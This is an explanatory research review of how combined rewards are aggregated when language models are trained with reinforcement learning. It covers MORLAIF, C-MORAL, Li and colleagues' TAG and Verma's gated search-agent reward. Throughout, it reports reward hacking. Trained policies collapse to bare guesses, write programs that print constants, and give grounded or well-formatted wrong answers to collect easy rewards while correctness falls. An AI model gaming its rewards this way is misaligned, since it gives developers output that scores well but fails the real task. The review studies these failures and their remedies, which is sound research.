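Williams's method, MORLAIF, trains separate preference models for about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity, sycophancy and conciseness, on judgements by GPT-3.5-Turbo. He combined their scores with seven rules: a weighted sum with fitted coefficients, the minimum, two softer rules (one of them a variance penalty), the median, the score a third of the way up from the lowest, and the geometric mean. He tested how well all of these except the variance penalty predicted the preferences in Anthropic's public data. All six beat a single preference model and did about equally well.

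He then trained GPT-2-medium, a very small language model, using each rule. GPT-4-Turbo preferred all the resulting policies to one trained on a single preference model, but the differences between the rules were no larger than noise. He concludes that splitting the judgement into principles may matter more than which rule recombines them. He notes that Bakker and co-authors found something similar when they combined different people's preferences.

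This test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. The fitted sum gave the sycophancy score a negative coefficient, because people in the data tended to choose the more sycophantic answer. The minimum can only count that score positively, yet even this reversal made no visible difference. The judge was also asked which answer was better overall, so the comparison wouldn't show whether one rule produced fewer answers with a serious flaw. Crowdworkers compared larger models, but only ones trained with the weighted sum.

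The opposite result comes from chemistry. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, train language models to modify a candidate drug molecule so that its deficient properties improve while the others stay within a narrow band. Each property v that needs improvement has a target T, and its score is

s = σ(α · (v − T))

so reaching the target always scores 0.5. The steepness α is larger for properties where a small change matters. For a property that should stay the same, the score is a product of two such curves, one for each edge of the band. With GRPO, the reward is the geometric mean of the scores. With GDPO, the soft minimum −log Σ exp(−A_k) combines the separately normalised scores A_k.

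Gao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained on examples of the task. The success rate is the share of molecules for which the model improved the target properties and kept the others stable. The strict rate includes only those molecules whose core structure the model also preserved.

| Reward | Success | Strict success | Similarity to the original molecule |
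|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean and sigmoid scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, soft minimum | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, soft minimum and sigmoid scores | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

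Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse than it was without reinforcement learning, but training with either non-linear rule did not. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the mean, which tends to improve easy properties at the expense of hard ones.

Differences in scale could explain part of the arithmetic mean's worse results. One property, how readily the molecule dissolves in fat, has a required margin of 1.0, while the margins for the others are 0.1 or 0.2. That property can easily dominate an arithmetic mean of raw values, whereas a geometric mean is insensitive to units. The table has no row for an arithmetic mean of sigmoid scores, which would separate the effect of scale from the effect of the type of mean. The GDPO results suggest that scale isn't the only cause, because GDPO already equalises the spread of each property and the arithmetic mean did even worse there.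 But GDPO can also magnify noise, and groups of only four molecules give a rough estimate of the spread.

The two studies also measure different things. In *C-MORAL*, a molecule with one unacceptable property is a failure however good the rest are, so the success rate directly rewards a rule that doesn't trade one property for another. The overall preferences in MORLAIF allow such trades. A developer whose users would reject an otherwise excellent answer for a single fault is in a position closer to the chemists', and has more reason to put in the effort of setting a reference point for every criterion.

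## What goes wrong when a language model is trained on combined rewards?

The drug-design experiments suggest that a non-linear rule can keep a model from sacrificing hard criteria to easy ones, but it doesn't always do so. Li and colleagues trained language models on pairs of rewards, one hard to earn and one easy. Correctness collapsed under the minimum rule and under a limit on average scores, as it did under the plain sum.

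### Why the easier criterion wins

Li and colleagues start with a simple model that has two criteria, each scored 1 or 0. The primary criterion, such as correctness, is hard to meet, and the auxiliary one, such as brevity, is easy. For a given prompt, the policy can take a shortcut, make a real attempt, or give an answer that meets neither criterion. A shortcut always meets the auxiliary criterion and occasionally meets the primary one.

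| | Meets both | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Real attempt | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η is the chance that an answer meets both criteria, and ρ is the chance that a real attempt succeeds when it doesn't. Write f(1, 0) for the reward when an answer meets only the primary criterion, f(0, 1) when it meets only the auxiliary one, and so on. The expected rewards are

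shortcut: η · f(1, 1) + (1 − η) · f(0, 1)

real attempt: η · f(1, 1) + (1 − η) · (ρ · f(1, 0) + (1 − ρ) · f(0, 0))

A symmetric rule treats the criteria alike, so f(0, 1) = f(1, 0). Subtracting the second line from the first gives

gap = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0))

The shortcut therefore gets a higher average reward whenever η and ρ are below 1 and the rule gives some reward for meeting only one criterion. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a real attempt is correct 91% of the time and a shortcut 10%, but under the plain sum the shortcut averages 1.10 points and the real attempt 1.01.

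Li and colleagues prove that the average GRPO update then leads to a policy that always takes the shortcut, whatever the starting probabilities. At the start of one simulation, 45% of answers were real attempts and 5% were shortcuts. Real attempts became more common at first, and then shortcuts replaced them. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. In one of their calculations it took a million updates, while their experiments ran for 500 steps.

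The shortcut is a worse outcome only if ρ · w_P is greater than w_A, where w_P and w_A are the values the developer actually places on the primary and auxiliary criteria. It isn't worse for a developer who values brevity as much as correctness. The model also holds η and ρ fixed, so its policy can't get better at solving problems or at solving them briefly, though a real policy might.

### The brevity experiment

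In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer under 200 tokens. The table shows results on 1,498 new problems. The first column, pass@4, is the share of problems where at least one of four sampled answers was correct. The other columns describe single answers.

| Reward used in training | Pass@4 | Correct | Short | Correct and short |
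|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 4.9% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Correctness alone | 63.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% | 11.8% |
| Plain average | 22.0% | 20.7% | 100% | 20.7% |
| Coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 20.5% | 100% | 20.5% |
| Limit on average scores | 22.2% | 20.6% | 100% | 20.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 20.2% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 43.8% | 70.5% | 33.2% |

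The five policies in the middle of the table all collapsed to giving an answer of about 9 tokens with no working. These answers were right about a fifth of the time.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes normalising each reward by its own variance, much as GDPO does, so that all rewards contribute evenly. It reports that this prevented GRPO from optimising one objective at the others' expense in bandit problems, translation and instruction following. It made no difference here, because equal influence doesn't protect correctness when brevity is much easier to achieve. The theorem doesn't cover this method, but Li and colleagues simulated the method in their simple model with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight. Training settled on the shortcut when η was below about 0.18, and above that the outcome depended on the starting policy.

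Training on the plain average produced roughly the behavior that its formula rewards. With one point per criterion, the collapsed policy earns 1.21 points per answer, compared with 0.70 for the policy trained on correctness alone and 1.14 for the policy in the last row. A developer who disliked this result would need to change the reward.

The run with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 failed in another way, because training didn't find a better policy that scores higher on the weighted sum. The run's final policy earns 0.28 on that sum, while the policy trained on correctness alone would earn 0.47. Under Li and colleagues' formal definition, multi-reward hacking requires the best policy under the combined reward to be the harmful one, so this result isn't evidence of it.

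### How a small coefficient can dominate

The cause is probably GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose none of eight answers is correct and two are short. With a coefficient of 0.1 for brevity, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the short answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. A coefficient of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient. The coefficient matters only in groups where some answers are correct.

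At the start of training, such groups were a minority. Only 4.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers were correct, so about two thirds of groups of eight would contain no correct answer even if all problems were equally hard. The 512-token limit on answers contributed to this. Answers averaged 497 tokens, so many were probably cut off before reaching a result.

In the simple model with η = 0, any coefficient below that of the primary criterion avoids the shortcut if real attempts succeed at least 75% of the time. If they succeed 20% of the time or less, even a coefficient a thousand times smaller leads to the shortcut. Training sets usually include some problems that the policy rarely solves, so no single coefficient is safe for every problem.

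Without the division, the model predicts that the policy makes real attempts whenever the ratio of the auxiliary coefficient to the primary one is less than ρ, which is a much more reasonable threshold. Li and colleagues trained models with Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, but only with equal coefficients. An obvious next experiment would be to run Dr. GRPO with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, since this might prevent this kind of collapse without a new aggregation rule.

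A second task rewarded negative final answers, imitating a flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution, so the two rewards are almost incompatible. Under the plain average, practically all answers became negative, and pass@4 fell to 4.1% for Qwen3-4B and 2.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. Reducing the auxiliary coefficient from 0.5 to 0.1, with 0.9 on the main reward, kept Qwen3-4B at 61.6% but only delayed the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B, which still fell to 4.0%.

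### Why the minimum and the constraint also failed

The minimum rule gives no reward for a short wrong answer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But it also gives no reward for a correct answer of 200 tokens or more. Before training, only 0.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers were both correct and short. A bare guess was right about 20% of the time, so guessing was probably the easiest way to increase the reward. Once the policy always guessed, it stopped producing the short solutions that could have increased the reward further. The policy in the last row of the table gave correct, short answers 33.2% of the time, so it would have scored higher under the minimum rule than the policy trained on that rule.

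The constrained method required that, on average, at least half the answers be short. It added brevity to the reward with a multiplier that started at 0.5 and fell when the requirement was met. Once more than half the answers were short, the multiplier dropped to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. But the policy finished with 9-token answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy still samples, so the brevity reward was removed too late to bring back the longer solutions.

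This is a weak test of constraints in general because the limit enforced brevity, which was already easy to achieve. A developer could instead set a minimum level of accuracy and reward brevity, but Li and colleagues didn't try this.

They also tried the log-sigmoid rule that Wang, Nagpal and co-authors developed for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. With yes-or-no scores, this rule is equivalent to the plain sum under GRPO. Each transformed score is either −2.13 or −0.13 with the settings used here, so meeting a criterion always adds 2 points, and GRPO's normalisation removes the difference in scale. The rule's collapse in these experiments therefore doesn't show how it works with continuous scores.

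Li and colleagues repeated the brevity task with Llama-3.1-8B and a limit of 128 tokens. The plain sum kept accuracy between 55% and 62%, but accuracy fell to between 26% and 29% in the log-sigmoid run, which is mathematically equivalent. Two runs with the same reward can therefore end very differently by chance, so small differences between methods may mean little.

The Llama results were also less one-sided. Before training, the 3B and 8B models had accuracies of 49.9% and 55.1% on an easier set of problems. The minimum rule kept accuracy between 55% and 62% on both models, and the constrained method kept it above 60%. Crediting brevity only for correct answers gave 66% for the 3B model and 63% for the 8B model, while training on correctness alone gave 77% for both. But when the extra reward was for negative answers, nearly all the other combined rewards destroyed accuracy on both models.

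None of these runs used a KL penalty. On the Qwen models, adding a penalty with β = 0.01 to the plain average didn't prevent the collapse, and with β = 1 the policy hardly learned anything. Li and colleagues tested no values in between, so a moderate penalty might have worked better.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The last row of the brevity table comes from Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG, which is Li and colleagues' remedy. For two criteria the reward is

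R = R_P · (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where R_P is the primary score, R_A the auxiliary score and λ a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is short or long, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1. Multiplying out the bracket shows that this is a sum with an interaction term and no separate credit for the auxiliary criterion:

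R = R_P / (1 + λ) + λ · R_P · R_A / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, this reward also averages correctness alone with the minimum of correctness and brevity. It differs from the minimum rule only in giving half a point to a long correct answer, which rewards the policy for learning to solve problems before it can solve them briefly.

Under this reward, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than with correctness alone, and pass@4 was 5.3 points lower. Qwen3-1.7B's answers became 33% shorter and its pass@4 fell from 48.1% to 45.3%. Varying the size of the bonus (λ) from 0.25 to 4 made little difference on the smaller model, whose accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for correctness alone.

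The gate doesn't stop short wrong answers from becoming more common. With λ = 1, 55% of the smaller model's answers were under 200 tokens, and about 70% of those were wrong. After training on correctness alone, 11% were that short. The policy seems to have learned to give short answers in general, even to problems that needed more work.

Li and colleagues found similar results on programming problems. The primary reward required a program to pass all tests. The auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds or, in a second version, under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program achieved. The results for Qwen3-4B are below.

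| Reward used in training | Pass@4, 60 ms version | Running time | Correct and faster than reference program | Pass@4, 3 ms version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 59.3% | 486 ms | 16.4% | 59.3% |
| Plain average | 35.0% | 63 ms | 20.1% | 10.8% |
| MO-GRPO | 37.2% | 49 ms | 20.8% | 12.3% |
| TAG | 59.5% | 434 ms | 21.5% | 58.5% |

When trained on the plain average of the rewards, the policy learned to write programs that printed a constant without reading the input. TAG kept the accuracy of correctness-only training. Its benefit for speed is less certain, because the test had only 185 problems and the share of fast, correct programs was barely higher than under the plain average. For Qwen3-1.7B, that share was lower with TAG (9.9%) than with correctness-only training (10.3%).

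The largest model in the study had 30 billion parameters. When it was trained on a plain sum that included the reward for negative answers, its accuracy matched correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 4.4%, while TAG ended at 71.1%. Checks before the drop would have shown no problem. In the brevity task, the plain sum did less damage to this model. Its accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 66.3% for TAG and 70.8% for correctness alone.

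### Choosing the primary criterion by policy drift

TAG needs one primary criterion, which Li and colleagues call the anchor. To choose it, they train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then measure how far each copy has moved from the original, using the same kind of KL divergence as in the usual penalty, divided by the number of tokens. The criterion whose copy has moved least becomes the anchor.

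The reasoning is that exploiting a reward often means doing something the original model almost never did. Suppose the original model uses a certain trick once in a million answers and the trained copy uses it in 5%. The divergence is then about 0.49, and it would be about 1.18 if the original model used the trick a million times less often. This divergence averages over the trained copy's answers, which include the trick. A divergence averaged over the original model's answers would be about 0.05 in both cases, because those answers hardly ever include it.

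The procedure chose correctness as the anchor every time. The copies trained on auxiliary rewards had drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness on the mathematics tasks, and 12 to 21 times as far on the programming tasks. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that small drift doesn't mean a criterion is important. In their simple model, the divergence after full training is −log of how often the original policy already behaved in the rewarded way. If 90% of a model's answers were already polite and 5% were correct, the divergence would be 0.11 for politeness and 3.0 for correctness, so the procedure would choose politeness as the anchor.

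A developer who already knows that correctness matters most can skip this step and use the gate directly. TAG doesn't apply when several criteria are essential, such as correctness and safety, and Li and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their one test with three rewards, for correctness, brevity and negative answers, still had a single anchor. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 45.2% with TAG and 1.8% with the plain sum.

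### A search agent whose rewards paid out separately

The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were deliberately easy to exploit. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure with rewards that a developer had chosen in earnest. This is the search agent mentioned earlier, whose training score looked healthy while its share of exactly right answers fell. It answered questions by querying a search tool, and its reward was

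R = F1 + w_g · grounding − w_c · cost − w_r · redundancy − w_a · invalid actions

F1 measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the known one. Grounding measures whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and the other terms penalise excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Verma added these terms because training on a reward for correctness alone had stalled, partly because the agent answered from memory instead of searching.

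An agent could earn credit for grounding and avoid the penalties without getting the answer right. After about 500 training steps, 26.8% of its answers to held-out questions were exact matches. After 1,000 steps this had fallen to 19.9%, even though the training score had risen to about 0.50. By then, about 88% of the answers were grounded and the agent made about one query per question. At step 1,302, output lengths grew out of control and training broke down. Verma doubled the maximum length, but the breakdown recurred at step 1,416, so a tight length limit wasn't the main cause.

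Verma then multiplied all the behavioural terms by a smooth gate:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (all the other terms)

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. An agent therefore earns nothing for a well-grounded answer that is completely wrong, and Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped. This is one developer's account of one project, but the remedy resembles TAG, which makes the idea they share more credible.

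The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers. An agent that makes twenty useless searches and then fails is penalized no more than one that fails after a single search, so the reward doesn't discourage waste on questions the agent can't answer. The developer could leave the cost penalty outside the gate, but the agent could then reduce that penalty by giving up early.

As with vetoes, GRPO learns nothing from either gated reward when every answer in a group has a primary score of zero. Verma recommends starting with supervised training, partial credit or easier problems when success is that rare.

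### Raising the coefficient of the lagging criterion

A gate requires someone to decide which criterion comes first. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the PrefMoE team, instead keep the weighted sum and adjust its coefficients. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, putting the reasoning and answer in the required tags, and length. The length limit was generous, with full credit up to 2,800 tokens, so a correct answer could often earn all three rewards.

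With equal coefficients, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had switched to short, correctly formatted, wrong answers. These reliably earn 2 of 3 points, but a long attempt at a hard problem can run past the length limit and earn none. Yuan and colleagues add that once such answers dominate, the groups contain too few correct answers for training to recover.

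Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the coefficients during training from each criterion's running mean μ_i, standard deviation σ_i and latest change in the mean Δ_i. It multiplies three factors:

S_i = softplus(k_s · (μ̄ − μ_i))

V_i = 1 + λ · σ_i / μ_i

P_i = softplus(−k_p · Δ_i)

where μ̄ is the average of all the means and softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x), a smooth function that is always positive. The first factor is large for a criterion that scores below the average, the second for one whose scores vary a lot relative to their mean, and the third for one that has stopped improving. The method then rescales the products so that the coefficients average 1.

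Suppose accuracy averages 0.3, format and length both average 0.9, and none of them is changing. With yes-or-no scores and the default settings of k_s = 5 and λ = 1, S is 2.13 for accuracy and 0.31 for each of the others, while V is 2.53 for accuracy and 1.33 for each of the others. The coefficients become 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 each for format and length, so accuracy counts about 13 times as much as either one.

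The table shows average scores on three mathematics benchmarks, with GRPO unless stated otherwise.

| Coefficients | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed, accuracy counting double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Equal, with GDPO | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| AMRP, with GDPO | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
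| Equal, with PPO | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| AMRP, with PPO | 57.8 | 49.3 | 59.4 |

AMRP had the highest accuracy with all three algorithms. Yuan and colleagues also say that it achieved the best overall trade-off between the rewards, but with GRPO its three scores average 66.8, compared with 75.4 for equal coefficients. The policy trained with equal coefficients was therefore better by the original, equally weighted reward, despite its poor accuracy. AMRP's result is preferable only because accuracy matters more than format, and the method doesn't take that into account. It favours whichever criterion lags, so it would favour a trivial one if that were the hardest to meet.

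Equal coefficients lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points relative to the untrained model with GDPO and PPO, but by 18.4 points with GRPO. Per-criterion normalisation therefore helped considerably here, although MO-GRPO, a close relative of GDPO, collapsed in Li and colleagues' experiments. Their 200-token limit ruled out many correct solutions, whereas a 2,800-token limit rules out few, which may partly explain the difference.

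It's also unclear how much the adaptation contributes. Yuan and colleagues didn't train a model on accuracy alone, and the only unequal fixed coefficients they tried gave accuracy double weight, far less than the ratio of 13 in the example above. Their main results come from single runs. Accuracy under AMRP ranged from 54.5 to 60.7 as they varied its settings, and was highest with the defaults. One of the three benchmarks, AIME, contained only 30 different problems.

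On questions that required cited sources, weighting the rewards equally improved citations much more than correctness. In one example, the retrieved text named the right person, Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, cited description of his government department and never gave his name. AMRP raised average correctness from 38.4 to 43.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 37.4 to 65.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of Llama's gain came from one dataset, where correctness rose from 14.8 to 65.3. The same automatic evaluators provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so the policy may have learned to score higher on those evaluators instead of answering better.

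### Does the same thing happen with learned reward models?

In all three accounts, the total reward rose while correctness fell, because the policy could earn the easier rewards without being correct. This happened even with rewards that measured what they were meant to, such as token count or use of the right tags. But the scores for correctness and the easier rewards mostly came from rules, programs or automatic comparisons with a reference.

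Only Yuan and colleagues also trained policies on a learned multi-criterion reward model, using ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence on prompts from HelpSteer2. Equal coefficients didn't cause a collapse. They raised Qwen3-4B's average score on new prompts from 57.9 to 78.9, and AMRP reached 79.5. The three scores were highly correlated, so improving one usually improved the others, which left little conflict for AMRP to correct.

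However, ArmoRM also scored the final answers. If a policy had learned to exploit ArmoRM's errors, for example through a style that raises all three scores, the results would still look like an improvement. None of the three scores fell as the others rose, but people or an independent reward model would have to judge the answers to determine whether they got better.

Learned scores could also change how the collapse happens. ArmoRM would give slightly different correctness scores to eight wrong answers, so correctness would still affect the ranking within the group, and a small coefficient could keep brevity's influence small. But if those differences are mostly noise, the policy would learn little about correctness, while the effect of a consistent reward for brevity could still accumulate over many groups. Li and colleagues' theory and experiments use only yes-or-no scores, so they don't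 show which effect would be stronger.
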